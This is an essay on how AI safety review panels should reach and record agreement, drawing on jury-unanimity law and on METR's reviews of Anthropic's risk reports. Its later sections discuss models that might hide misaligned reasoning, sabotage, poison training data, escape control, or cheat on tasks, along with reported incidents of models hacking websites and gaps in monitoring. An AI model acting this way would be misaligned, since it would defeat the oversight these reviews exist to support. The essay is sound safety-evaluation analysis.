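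Defenders of the distinction reply that some version of it is unavoidable. Witnesses are often unsure about details, and a killer who destroys the evidence would benefit if jurors had to agree on how the victim died. Someone has to decide which facts matter enough to require agreement. Souter thought this was a choice about values that an elected legislature should usually make. Critics are right that no formula identifies the correct level of detail, but it doesn't follow that every choice is equally good. Scalia's example of the two assaults is persuasive because the jurors would not even agree on who the victim was.

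The rule also treats two very different juries alike. In one, every juror thinks there is a 60% chance that the victim in the burned house died by strangling and a 39% chance that the killer used the fire. Each is 99% sure of murder, but none could name the method beyond a reasonable doubt. Requiring agreement on the method would acquit a defendant whose guilt they hardly doubt. In the other jury, six are certain that the defendant strangled her, and six are equally certain that he used the fire instead. Each half thinks the other has misread the evidence, which should make both less sure of their own reading. Both juries return the same general verdict, so the court cannot tell them apart.

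## Choosing what a review panel must agree on

Criminal courts generally require jurors to agree on the elements of a crime but not on the means of committing it. A review panel could similarly require its members to agree on the necessary parts of a safety case but not on which alternative argument succeeds. How well this works depends on how closely a panel's job resembles a jury's.

### How a review panel differs from a jury

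| | Criminal jury | Review panel |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the defendant commit this crime? | How likely is it that the system is safe enough for the stated use? |
| Answer | Guilty or not guilty, without reasons | A degree of confidence, with reasons and conditions |
| Who has to prove the claim | The prosecution | The developer |
| Worse mistake | Convicting an innocent person | Accepting an unsafe system that harms other people |
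| After the decision | An acquittal is final | Reviewers can change their finding when the evidence changes |

In both trials and safety reviews, the side making the claim has to prove it, so accepting a safety case corresponds to convicting a defendant. But a high standard of proof in a trial protects the accused, who is present and has a lawyer, while in a safety review it protects the public, who usually have no representative there. The developer bears the burden of any delay.

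Deadlock also has different consequences for juries and review panels. Povilonis (2026) points out in *Nonunanimous Acquittals* that 49 states require unanimity to acquit as well as to convict. One dissenting juror therefore causes a mistrial, not an acquittal, and prosecutors can usually try the defendant again. A developer whose reviewers can't agree can likewise return with better evidence, but in the meantime the panel, unlike a jury, can accept a narrower claim, such as one that covers release to only a few hundred vetted customers.

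Jurors don't have to explain their verdict, so an appeal court that has only a general verdict has to guess which argument they relied on. *Twelve Angrier Men* (Curci, 2019) proposes that American criminal juries give their reasons, as Spanish juries do, so that judges can review them. Review panels can already give reasons. When a panel records which argument each reviewer relied on, a later reader can work out whether the acceptance still holds if one argument fails.

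### Necessary subclaims and alternative arguments

Reviewers need to agree on every subclaim that must be true for the safety case to hold. In the running example, a reviewer who doubts that the developer tested the version it will release has a reason to reject the case, whatever the other reviewers think of arguments A and B.

Each reviewer also has to consider the necessary subclaims together. Porat and Posner observe in *Aggregation and Law* (2012) that jurors could find each of two elements of burglary proved beyond a reasonable doubt and still reasonably doubt that both are true. If two independent elements are each 95% likely, the chance of both is only about 90%. Porat and Posner find the law unclear on whether such a defendant should go free. In a safety review, the acceptance threshold applies to the top claim, so it is clearer that accepting each subclaim separately is not enough.

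Reviewers don't need to agree on which alternative argument establishes a subclaim, as long as each has enough confidence in the subclaim itself. Washington State requires that the evidence be able to support every alternative means of committing a crime that is put to the jury. This suggests that a developer shouldn't offer an argument as sufficient if no reasonable reviewer could accept the case on that argument alone. Sagi's *Aggregating Is Aggravating* proposes a similar restriction for Arizona, under which prosecutors could present only the theories for which they had already shown a grand jury sufficient evidence.

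This condition would stop a reviewer from relying on a hopeless argument by mistake, but the panel should still keep the evidence from any argument it discards. If two arguments meet the threshold only when combined, the developer should present them as one argument and show how likely they are to fail together.

### A juror who is 60% sure of one theory and 39% sure of another

In the burned house example, one juror is 60% sure that the defendant strangled the woman and 39% sure that the defendant killed her with the fire. The two theories are incompatible, so the juror can add the figures and be 99% sure that the defendant killed her. Nearly all of the juror's 40% doubt about strangling is belief that the defendant killed her with the fire.

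The total is high because the evidence connects the theories. The defendant set out to kill her and she died, so evidence against strangling is evidence for the fire. If a pathologist ruled out strangling, the juror's confidence in murder would fall only to 39/40, or 97.5%. If the juror were instead 60% sure of one crime and 39% sure of an unrelated one, the chance of at least one would be 75.6%, and disproving the more likely crime would lower that to 39%.

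Sachs (2023), in *Alternative Theories of the Crime*, explains the distinction with a traffic light. Someone who sees a red light can infer that the light is "green or red", but only because they saw red. A colour-blind man who can tell that the light is working and isn't yellow reaches the same conclusion without knowing the colour. Sachs calls the colour-blind man's belief independent because it doesn't rest on either alternative. Sachs would let jurors convict if they all agree on one theory, or if they all have an independent belief that one of the theories is true. Westen and Ow (2007), in *Reaching Agreement on When Jurors Must Agree*, similarly ask whether the evidence shows that a defendant who didn't use one means must have used another. The juror in the burned house case could vote to convict under either proposal.

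Courts add probabilities within a single element. Porat and Posner describe a parked car that rolls downhill because the driver either didn't set the brake, didn't turn the wheels towards the kerb or didn't leave the car in gear. A court can find the driver at fault without deciding which. But courts refuse to add probabilities across separate offences. In *Aggregating Probabilities Across Cases*, Harel and Porat imagine a defendant who is 90% likely to have committed a rape and 90% likely to have picked a pocket on another occasion. If conviction requires 95%, he goes free on both charges, although there is a 99% chance that he committed at least one of the crimes.

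There are several reasons for the law's caution:

- **Weak charges.** Porat and Posner, who would like courts to add probabilities more often, accept that prosecutors might bring many weak charges instead of proving one, and that the defence would have to answer them all.
- **Unclear verdicts.** A conviction for "rape or larceny" wouldn't tell the public what the defendant had done.
- **Conflicting certainty.** The law professor Scott Howe, whom Sachs quotes, argues that if jurors firmly believe different theories, there is serious doubt that any of the theories is true.
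- **Less reliable witnesses.** In a model by Pei and Strulovici (2021), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, convicting people on the combined probability makes accusations less informative. Offenders respond by committing at most one crime, so a real witness expects no support from a second one and is more reluctant to come forward.

Reviewers who are certain of conflicting things are as worrying as jurors who are. Weak arguments are a similar problem to weak charges because the developer decides how many arguments to submit. Unclear verdicts matter less in a review, since a finding that "the model lacks the ability or the safeguards would hold" doesn't label anyone a criminal.

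A reviewer can't simply add their confidence in A to their confidence in B, because both arguments can be sound at once. But suppose the reviewer is 60% sure that the model lacks the ability, and 39% sure that it has the ability but the safeguards would stop misuse. These possibilities exclude each other, so the reviewer is 99% sure of the top claim. B's 39% is low only because the reviewer thinks the safeguards probably won't be needed. If the model does have the ability, the reviewer is 97.5% confident that they would work. B therefore meets a 95% threshold when the reviewer assumes that A has failed.

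### What one dissent is worth

One dissent blocks a unanimous verdict, however strong the other jurors' reasons are, but a panel judging the probability that a case is safe can weigh the dissent against the other opinions. Suppose safe and unsafe cases are equally common, and each reviewer independently reaches the right answer 80% of the time. If two reviewers accept a case and one rejects it, the odds that it is safe are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If all three accept it, the odds are 64 to 1, or about 98.5%. Four acceptances and one rejection also give 64 to 1. With a threshold of 95%, one dissent is enough to stop a panel of three from accepting the case, but not a panel of five.

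Counting votes like this makes sense only if the panel knows nothing about the members' reasons for their votes. If the dissenter found that the developer tested the wrong version, the panel should reject the case even if every other member accepted it.

Unanimous agreement can be weaker evidence than a majority with one dissenter. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* analyses a Talmudic rule under which the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. Dewan argues that a powerful person who controlled the court would get a unanimous verdict, so a lone dissent showed that the judges were free.

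In Dewan's model, a 10% chance that someone had secured all three reviewers' votes in advance would cut the odds after three acceptances from 64:1 to about 5:1. If that chance were above about 14%, three acceptances would be weaker evidence than two acceptances and a rejection. The same calculation applies to honest reviewers who might all have relied on the same misleading evidence. A panel should therefore find out who chose the reviewers and whether they all depended on the developer for their information. It shouldn't copy the Sanhedrin and reject every case that all its members accept, because good cases often convince everyone.

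### Error rates of voting rules

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, studied how many committee members should have to approve a project. Requiring more votes lets fewer bad projects through but blocks more good ones. The table gives the error rates for three independent reviewers who each wrongly accept 20% of unsafe cases and wrongly reject 20% of safe ones.

| Votes needed to accept | Unsafe cases accepted | Safe cases rejected |
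|---|---|---|
| One of three | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| Two of three (majority) | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Three of three (unanimity) | 0.8% | 48.8% |

Compared with a majority, unanimity prevents 9.6 wrong acceptances in every 100 unsafe cases but adds 38.4 wrong rejections in every 100 safe ones. If safe and unsafe cases are equally common, unanimity is better under Sah and Stiglitz's condition when a wrong acceptance is more than four times as bad as a wrong rejection. If nine out of ten cases are safe, a wrong acceptance must be more than 36 times as bad. A catastrophe could easily be that much worse than a few months' delay, though a minor risk might not be.

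Unanimity prevents so many wrong acceptances only because the reviewers' mistakes are independent. Each reviewer might still wrongly accept 20% of unsafe cases, but if a shared flaw in the evidence misleads all three in some of those cases, requiring unanimity won't stop the panel from accepting them.

| Unsafe cases in which a shared flaw misleads everyone | Accepted by unanimity | Accepted by majority |
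|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| 5% | 5.4% | 11.4% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 13.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |

If the reviewers' mistakes about safe cases remain independent, requiring unanimity still rejects 48.8% of those cases. In the 10% row, it therefore causes as many wrong rejections as before but prevents less than a third as many wrong acceptances. The panel would gain more by giving one reviewer different evidence.

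Votes also don't show how sure each reviewer is. With a 95% threshold, a reviewer who is 94% confident and one who is 10% confident both vote no. Asking reviewers for their confidence as a number preserves the difference, although the panel then has to decide how to combine the numbers.

### The argument against unanimity

These error rates assume that reviewers vote as their own evidence suggests. Feddersen and Pesendorfer argue in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that a unanimity rule gives jurors a reason to vote against their own evidence.

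Suppose that, for the same three reviewers, both kinds of mistake are equally bad and safe and unsafe cases are equally common. Under unanimity, a reviewer who privately thinks the case is unsafe can change the outcome only if the other two accept. But if they accept, two opinions out of three favour safety, so the reviewer might as well accept too. If everyone always reasoned this way, the votes would carry no information. The model instead predicts an equilibrium in which doubtful reviewers accept the case about 29% of the time. The panel would then accept 7.9% of unsafe cases instead of 0.8%, and still reject 37% of safe ones. With 12 such reviewers, it would accept 13.9% of unsafe cases. Feddersen and Pesendorfer conclude that a larger jury may convict more innocent people.

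A high threshold can remove this incentive in a small panel. If each of three reviewers wants 95% confidence, a reviewer with doubts would be only 80% confident even if the other two accepted, and so has no reason to hide those doubts. In a panel of five, acceptance by the other four would raise that reviewer's confidence above 95%, and the incentive would return.

Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) replies that real juries can end in a mistrial and that jurors talk to each other. If the model includes either feature, honest voting is rational under fairly general conditions, and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three and six people faced a similar decision. Under unanimity, many people voted against their own information, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted, but the groups still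 made the equivalent of a wrongful conviction less often than under majority rule.

Review panels can discuss a case for days, so Coughlan's reply applies to them at least as well as to juries. But people with a veto may not speak frankly if they want different outcomes. Feddersen later told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity seemed to promote discussion less well than some people had thought. Asking reviewers for signed, written opinions before they vote would reduce the problem, because a reviewer who voted strategically would have to contradict their own opinion.

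Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, suggest a compromise in which members can accept, reject or veto. A proposal passes if a majority accepts it and nobody vetoes it, so a member with mild doubts can vote no without blocking it alone. In their example, three people each have a two-thirds chance of judging a reform correctly. The group decides correctly about 65% of the time under unanimity and 74% with the veto rule, which is the best possible with three such opinions. The advantage disappears if members never cast an ordinary "no" vote.

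A safety panel could adopt this rule and require reviewers to identify a specific defeater when they veto. The developer would then know what to fix, and a reviewer with only a vague worry could record it without stopping the release.

### Whether to demand one agreed argument

A stricter panel could accept a case only if every member finds the same argument sufficient. The best reason for this rule is that developers can submit many arguments. Suppose a system is unsafe and every argument for its safety is unsound, but each argument has an independent 20% chance of convincing each of three reviewers.

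| Unsound arguments submitted | All three accept the claim, for any reason | All three accept the same argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 30.4% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 71.1% | 7.7% |

If a safety case offers ten bad arguments, most reviewers will find at least one convincing. Even a unanimous panel then offers little protection unless its members must all accept the same argument.

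Reviewers could instead become stricter as the number of arguments grows. With ten arguments, however, each reviewer would have to reduce the chance of accepting any one bad argument from 20% to about 2.2% to keep the chance of accepting at least one at 20%. Limiting the developer to its two or three best arguments would be easier.

Requiring reviewers to agree on one argument also makes the panel reject safe systems more often. If a developer submits two sound arguments and each reviewer has an independent 80% chance of recognising each one, all three reviewers accept the claim 88.5% of the time, but they all accept the same argument only 76.2% of the time.

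Irreversible harm is another reason for the strict rule, since nobody can recall a stolen model or undo an epidemic. But severe harm is a reason to demand less doubt about the top claim, and agreement on one argument doesn't guarantee less doubt. Reviewers who all have 95% confidence in A and none in B have more doubt about the top claim than reviewers who have 90% confidence in each argument and 98% confidence that at least one holds. Supporters of the strict rule can answer that the 98% depends on how likely the arguments are to fail together, which reviewers can rarely measure. This is a good answer when the arguments share important assumptions or nobody has checked whether they do.

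An agreed argument also makes clear what the developer is accountable for. At the 2002 trial of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, prosecutors offered three theories of which employee had corruptly persuaded others to destroy documents. The judge told the jurors they had to agree that at least one employee had acted corruptly, but not on which one. A panel that accepted a safety case in this way might leave the developer unsure whether it had to preserve the conditions for argument A, argument B or both. The panel can avoid this without agreeing on one argument by recording each reviewer's grounds and requiring the developer to report any change that affects either argument.

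For risks of irreversible catastrophe, a sensible default is to require all reviewers to accept the same argument. The panel should relax this only if every reviewer has examined both arguments, answered the objections to them and estimated how likely they are to fail together. The two reviewers in the running example haven't yet done this. The one who trusts the ability tests still has to answer the other's suspicion that the tests missed something, and the one who trusts the safeguards has to explain why attackers wouldn't get past them within weeks.

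## How outside reviewers of AI risk reports record their findings

When reviewers accept a case for different reasons, anyone who relies on their finding needs to know those reasons. The most detailed public examples are METR's five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, published between October 2025 and November 2026. A risk report resembles a safety case, but Anthropic uses it to describe how much risk it thinks its models pose, not to argue that the risk is below a fixed limit. METR therefore had no acceptance threshold to apply and had to decide whether it agreed with descriptions such as "very low but not negligible".

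### Scales and grades

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the earliest of the five, assesses each major claim on three scales. Analytical rigour covers whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the developer is realistic about its strength. Adequacy of information covers whether the developer explains its evidence clearly or leaves gaps that it could easily fill. Agreement is METR's own opinion of the claim, which may draw on evidence from outside the report. METR can therefore criticise an argument and still agree with its conclusion.

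METR also grades each of its objections as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't affect the key conclusion, and a critical issue probably does affect it. METR used the same scales and grades in its next two reviews, with slightly different wording. It found no critical issues in any of the three reviews.

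The grades measure an objection by its effect on the conclusion, which is a weakness when a case contains alternative arguments. Suppose a reviewer of the running example trusts argument A, that the model lacks the ability, and learns that attackers can get past the safeguards in argument B within a day. B fails, but A still supports the conclusion, so the reviewer grades the flaw only "significant". If A failed a year later, the same flaw in B would become "critical" even though the safeguards had not changed. A reviewer could avoid this by grading each objection twice, once for its effect on the argument and once for its effect on the conclusion.

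### October 2025: three claims about Claude Opus 4

Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute to a later catastrophe. It made three general claims:

1. Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of work without help.
2. On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
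3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

METR agreed with the claim about unreliability, "mostly" agreed with the other two, and agreed that the risk was very low.

Each claim could be an alternative argument, but in practice the claims depended on each other. A model would be safe if it were too unreliable to carry out a plot, had no dangerous goals, or couldn't hide what it did from someone watching, and any one of these would be enough. But Anthropic used the model's unreliability as a reason to think that it was not concealing a deceptive motive. Much of the evidence about its goals came from alignment assessments, which a model that was good at hiding could distort.

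METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might have learned in training not to write down its misaligned reasoning, which would let it hide its goals without complicated planning. This weakened both the claim about hiding and the claim about goals. METR still accepted the conclusion, citing its experience with earlier models and the limited capabilities of Opus 4. Its acceptance therefore seems to have depended on the claim about unreliability, although METR did not say so.

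METR asked Anthropic to label which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence had come out differently or turned out to be wrong. METR graded the omission of these labels as minor, which seems too lenient. Later models were certain to be more reliable than Opus 4, so readers needed to know whether the conclusion would then fail or only lose some support.

Anthropic also divided the risk into nine complementary pathways, such as poisoning the training data of future models or escaping from the company's control. METR gave a verdict on each pathway and a separate one on whether low risk in all nine would mean low risk overall, which checks whether the list is complete.

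### What METR's access revealed

METR read the unredacted report and samples of Anthropic's test data. It also sent the company a checklist of assumptions it expected the report's argument to depend on. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model during training for writing down deceptive reasoning. Such penalties might teach the model to hide that reasoning.

Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who had accepted the first answer would have relied on an assurance that may have been false, even though Anthropic had apparently given it in good faith.

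METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, but had spoken to only one by the time it finished. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, partly because Anthropic had corrected its report.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) received an external review and an internal one, which Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. Both reviews endorsed the company's assessment of the risk but raised doubts about some of the arguments and evidence. Anthropic agreed with most of the criticism and published the report without waiting for a consensus.

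The agreement between METR and Anthropic's internal reviewers is weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be, because METR had seen a draft of the internal review and both teams depended on Anthropic for most of their information. An outside reviewer could write down a provisional verdict before reading the internal review. Publishing both reviews, as Anthropic did, at least lets readers see where their objections differ.

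### March 2026: uncertain about one claim

By early 2026 Anthropic had released a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, and supported a similar conclusion with four claims. The table gives the verdicts in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict |
|---|---|
| 1. Its current training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals | Agree |
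| 2. Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Agree |
| 3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain |
| 4. The model's limits make ambitious harm very difficult under the company's monitoring and security | Agree, with significant issues |

Claims 2 and 3 are complementary, so METR's agreement with Claim 2 provides little assurance while METR remains uncertain about Claim 3. Claims 1 and 4 are closer to alternatives, because one concerns the model's goals and the other concerns what it could do.

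Because the alignment assessment was in doubt, the conclusion depended more on the other two claims, but METR had reservations about both. It knew of cases in which Opus 4.6 had cheated on tasks, which fitted poorly with the claim about training. It also thought that Anthropic had very limited evidence for an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR also recorded which pathways the doubt about Claim 3 affected, lowering its verdict to "mostly agree" for the three that relied on the alignment assessment.

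The weeks of public use without a major incident, which added to METR's confidence, are probably not strong evidence. If a dangerous model had a one in five chance of causing a visible incident in that time, and a safe model had none, the lack of incidents would multiply the odds of safety by 1/0.8, or 1.25, and raise 90% confidence to about 92%. It is even weaker evidence about poisoned training data or hidden flaws in code, whose effects might appear only years later. Anthropic also could not have used this evidence when deciding whether to release the model.

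An exchange between Anthropic and METR shows why a reviewer should find out how evidence failed. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was unusually good at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and probably overstated this ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

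METR labelled some objections "resolved by private correspondence", so readers can see that METR raised them and that Anthropic's public report doesn't contain the whole answer. METR also published reviews of two drafts of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and listed the two significant and six minor issues that Anthropic's revisions had removed.

### May 2026: a good conclusion without a good argument

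The next review covered Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic argued first that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, and second that this was enough to consider the risk from automated research low for now. The argument needs both steps. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed with the first step, was uncertain about the second, and agreed with the conclusion.

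METR doubted that the statement was enough, because AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, for example if models ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction. METR's second reason was that Anthropic had treated AI research as an early warning for other fields without arguing that models would automate AI research before those fields.

The main evidence about the model's ability was a survey in which 16 employees judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so every employee could have chosen it while thinking the chance was 45%. The employees also learned from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a danger threshold.

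Five of the 16 employees initially gave more worrying answers. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR rated the miscount a significant issue in its original review, then removed it from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the error. METR published both versions and recommended the original, which records the mistake and METR's response.

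METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because the public had used the model for months without credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field of research. Without that outside evidence, METR would have asked for much more information and might have called some of the issues critical. Its published grades therefore assess the conclusion with the outside evidence included, rather than the case as Anthropic submitted it.

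### Accepting a conclusion for the reviewer's own reasons

METR concluded that the risk was very low but that Anthropic's report had not shown this. Someone deciding whether to withdraw Opus 4.6 mainly needs the first finding. A single verdict of "accept" would have hidden the second finding, which matters to someone deciding whether to trust Anthropic's next report.

Reviewers should consider good evidence of safety even if the developer left it out, but a reviewer who adds such evidence is making a new argument that nobody has reviewed. METR's tests of Opus 4.6, for example, relied on their own assumptions, which METR was not well placed to judge impartially. The developer also has no obligation to make sure the new argument stays true.

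Suppose a reviewer of the running example rejects both A and B but accepts the top claim because another company's equally capable model has been available for a year, so the new model would add little risk. That argument fails if the other company withdraws its model, and the developer may not notice. The reviewer should therefore write out the argument with its assumptions, have someone else examine it, and ask the developer to add it to the safety case. Until the developer does so, the reviewer should record that the claim is acceptable but the safety case is not.

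### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued in much more detail that the risk from misalignment was low. It divided the risk into three complementary parts, which thezvi explains in *Anthropic Risk Report*: misalignment the company knows about, unknown misalignment that appears in a broad range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances.

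One part, however, had several arguments for the same claim. Anthropic said that severe, unknown misalignment across many situations was "very unlikely", and supported this with four narrower claims. Experience with its earlier models and the alignment assessment each suggested that such misalignment was "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately harmful training and an examination of the actual training each made it "somewhat unlikely". None of the four reached "very unlikely" by itself, so a reviewer can tell from the wording alone that they supported the claim jointly and were not alternatives.

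Anthropic also acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert abilities, such as reasoning that monitors can't see. Its claims together pointed to a very low risk, but it rated the risk as low instead because of the greater uncertainty.

thezvi doubted that the company would notice serious misbehaviour. In one set of tests, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic discovered this only in a later review of its records. This is an undercutting defeater for any argument that the company would have seen trouble if there had been any. Anthropic's report also contains a review by Claude, which can help to find mistakes but can't provide independent assurance about Claude's own goals.

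Outside reviewers examined different parts of Anthropic's Risk Report and had very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, they questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

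The assessment of automated research was much deeper. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed Anthropic's staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because a model can be safe enough today even if the conditions for reopening its safety case have been met.

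In September 2026 another outside group reviewed an inability argument much like A. Anthropic had concluded that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. The group agreed that this was likely, but objected that the conclusion depended on the judgement of very few experts, perhaps fewer than ten, with only three for chemical weapons. It also suspected that one automated test had given the model too little computing time. Because the group had access only to public evidence, its agreement could only be conditional on that evidence.

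### Disagreement within a reviewing team

METR published a longer report on the pace of Anthropic's research alongside its November review. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Scripps News reported that METR's team had disagreements and uncertainty but as a whole believed the rate had doubled.

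When a team reports a range, such as 1.3 to 3, readers can't tell whether its members disagree. Every member might be unsure where in the range the figure lies, or half might be confident that it is near 1.3 and the other half that it is near 3. In the second case, somebody has probably misread the evidence, and readers would want to know each side's reasons.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, went further than the published review. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes her as saying that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already. A finding of "plausible" could lead to a different decision than a finding of "already crossed." If a panel member holds the stronger view, it belongs in the finding, with reasons, so that decision-makers don't have to learn of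 it from social media.

### Vetoes and redactions

A developer's control over publication can also affect what a finding contains. The table compares the terms of METR's five reviews.

| Review | Anthropic's rights | Effect on the text |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Review before publication, under a confidentiality agreement | No changes |
| March 2026 | Veto and redaction | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less |
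| May 2026 | Veto and redaction | No redactions |
| October 2026 | Veto and redaction | No redactions; METR made minor changes after feedback |
| November 2026 | Redaction of non-public information | METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions |

A developer's veto over publication is worrying even if it is never used, because reviewers may soften their criticism to avoid triggering it. Anthropic let METR say publicly that the March and May reviews were under way, so people would at least have noticed if either had never been published. METR has since obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The participating companies had no right to approve its publication, although METR said that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

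More access can also make a finding harder for the public to check. Anthropic removed from the November report on the pace of research most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. According to Infobae, METR warned that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions, and that publishing the details could help other companies speed up. His full statement is in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

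There may be a good reason to withhold the evidence, but readers still can't check the conclusion. METR had the right to say whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information. Every finding should include such a statement for each argument, because a reader might be able to check one argument in full but have to take another on trust.

### What a finding should contain

The table shows a possible finding for the running example, using the earlier figures for Reviewer 1, who trusts the ability tests, and Reviewer 2, who trusts the safeguards. Because the two don't yet agree on an argument, the panel accepts only a narrower claim.

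| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Accept for 300 vetted customers; not yet for general release |
| Argument A: the model lacks the ability | Reviewer 1: sufficient, 97%. Reviewer 2: insufficient, 60%, because the tests may have missed some abilities |
| Argument B: the safeguards would stop misuse | Reviewer 1: insufficient, 60%, because attackers may get past them within weeks. Reviewer 2: sufficient, 97% |
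| What the conclusion rests on | Reviewer 1: A. Reviewer 2: B. Both: the vetting of customers |
| Evidence that readers can't check | The monitoring records, which only Reviewer 2 saw |
| Reviewers' own evidence | None |
| Dissent | Reviewer 2 considers the limit on customers unnecessary |
| Conditions | The company screens every conversation and prevents theft of the model |
| Events that reopen the case | A more capable version; a public method of defeating the safeguards; any gap in screening longer than a day |

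Reviewers can recommend a change without making their agreement conditional on it. In March 2026, METR recommended that Anthropic extend monitoring of its programming tool, Claude Code, from about 10% of use to nearly all of it, but METR's agreement did not depend on this. If the report's conclusion depends on the monitoring, reviewers should make wider coverage a condition, because 10% may be far too little. If one conversation in ten is sampled at random, misuse that takes a single conversation escapes monitoring 90% of the time, and misuse spread over 20 conversations still escapes about 12% of the time.

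The events that reopen a case should be specific. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 listed claims that had to remain true for its conclusion to cover later models. METR wanted to add the claim that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale, because otherwise the argument about sabotage inside other AI companies would be much weaker. This entry is useful because it links a specific event to the argument that the event would weaken.

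METR also promised an updated review if Anthropic changed its report in ways that materially affected METR's opinions. That promise covers changes to the document but not new discoveries. According to METR's *Updates*, two weeks after publishing the March review, METR announced that one of its staff had found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. Claim 4 depended on those systems. METR should have stated in its finding on Claim 4 what kind of vulnerability would reopen it.

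### When argument A lapses

Argument A is likely to fail eventually, because developers keep making their models more capable. If the safety case stays the same while this happens, its conclusion depends more and more on Argument B.

If the threshold is 95%, the chance that argument A fails multiplied by the chance that argument B fails when A has failed can be at most 5%. The table gives invented figures for a series of models.

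| Model | Doubt about A | Highest acceptable chance that B fails if A has failed |
|---|---|---|
| The one under review | 3% | 100% (B is not needed) |
| Its successor | 10% | 50% |
| A later model that fails most of the proxy tasks | 40% | 12.5% |
| A model that passes them all | 100% | 5% |

The panel can use the same calculation to decide when to reopen the case. Reviewer 1 has 3% doubt about A and 2% doubt about the top claim, which implies that B would fail in two thirds of the situations in which A fails. This reviewer's confidence in the top claim falls below 95% once the doubt about A exceeds 7.5%, so the panel should reopen the case long before the model passes the proxy tasks. Reviewer 2's figures imply that B would fail in only 5% of those situations, so this reviewer would still have exactly 95% confidence in the top claim if A failed.

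Reviewer 1's confidence in B should also depend on why A failed. If the red team overlooked an obvious method of attack, Reviewer 1 should also put less trust in the team's tests of the safeguards. If A fails only because a new model is more capable, Reviewer 1 could start from 60% confidence in B and lower it because attackers have a stronger incentive. In both cases, confidence in B is far below the threshold.

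Once B is the only argument, the developer has to test the safeguards on a model that has the dangerous ability and make a separate argument about stolen copies. The safeguards also have to work all the time. While A was sound, a month without monitoring would have been a fault in a backup, but now it would leave the claim unsupported.

Anthropic has already reached this stage for known chemical and biological weapons, as opposed to new ones. It treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training, so it has to rely on safeguards. In August 2026 it disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. It then raised its risk rating for that period, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the changes.
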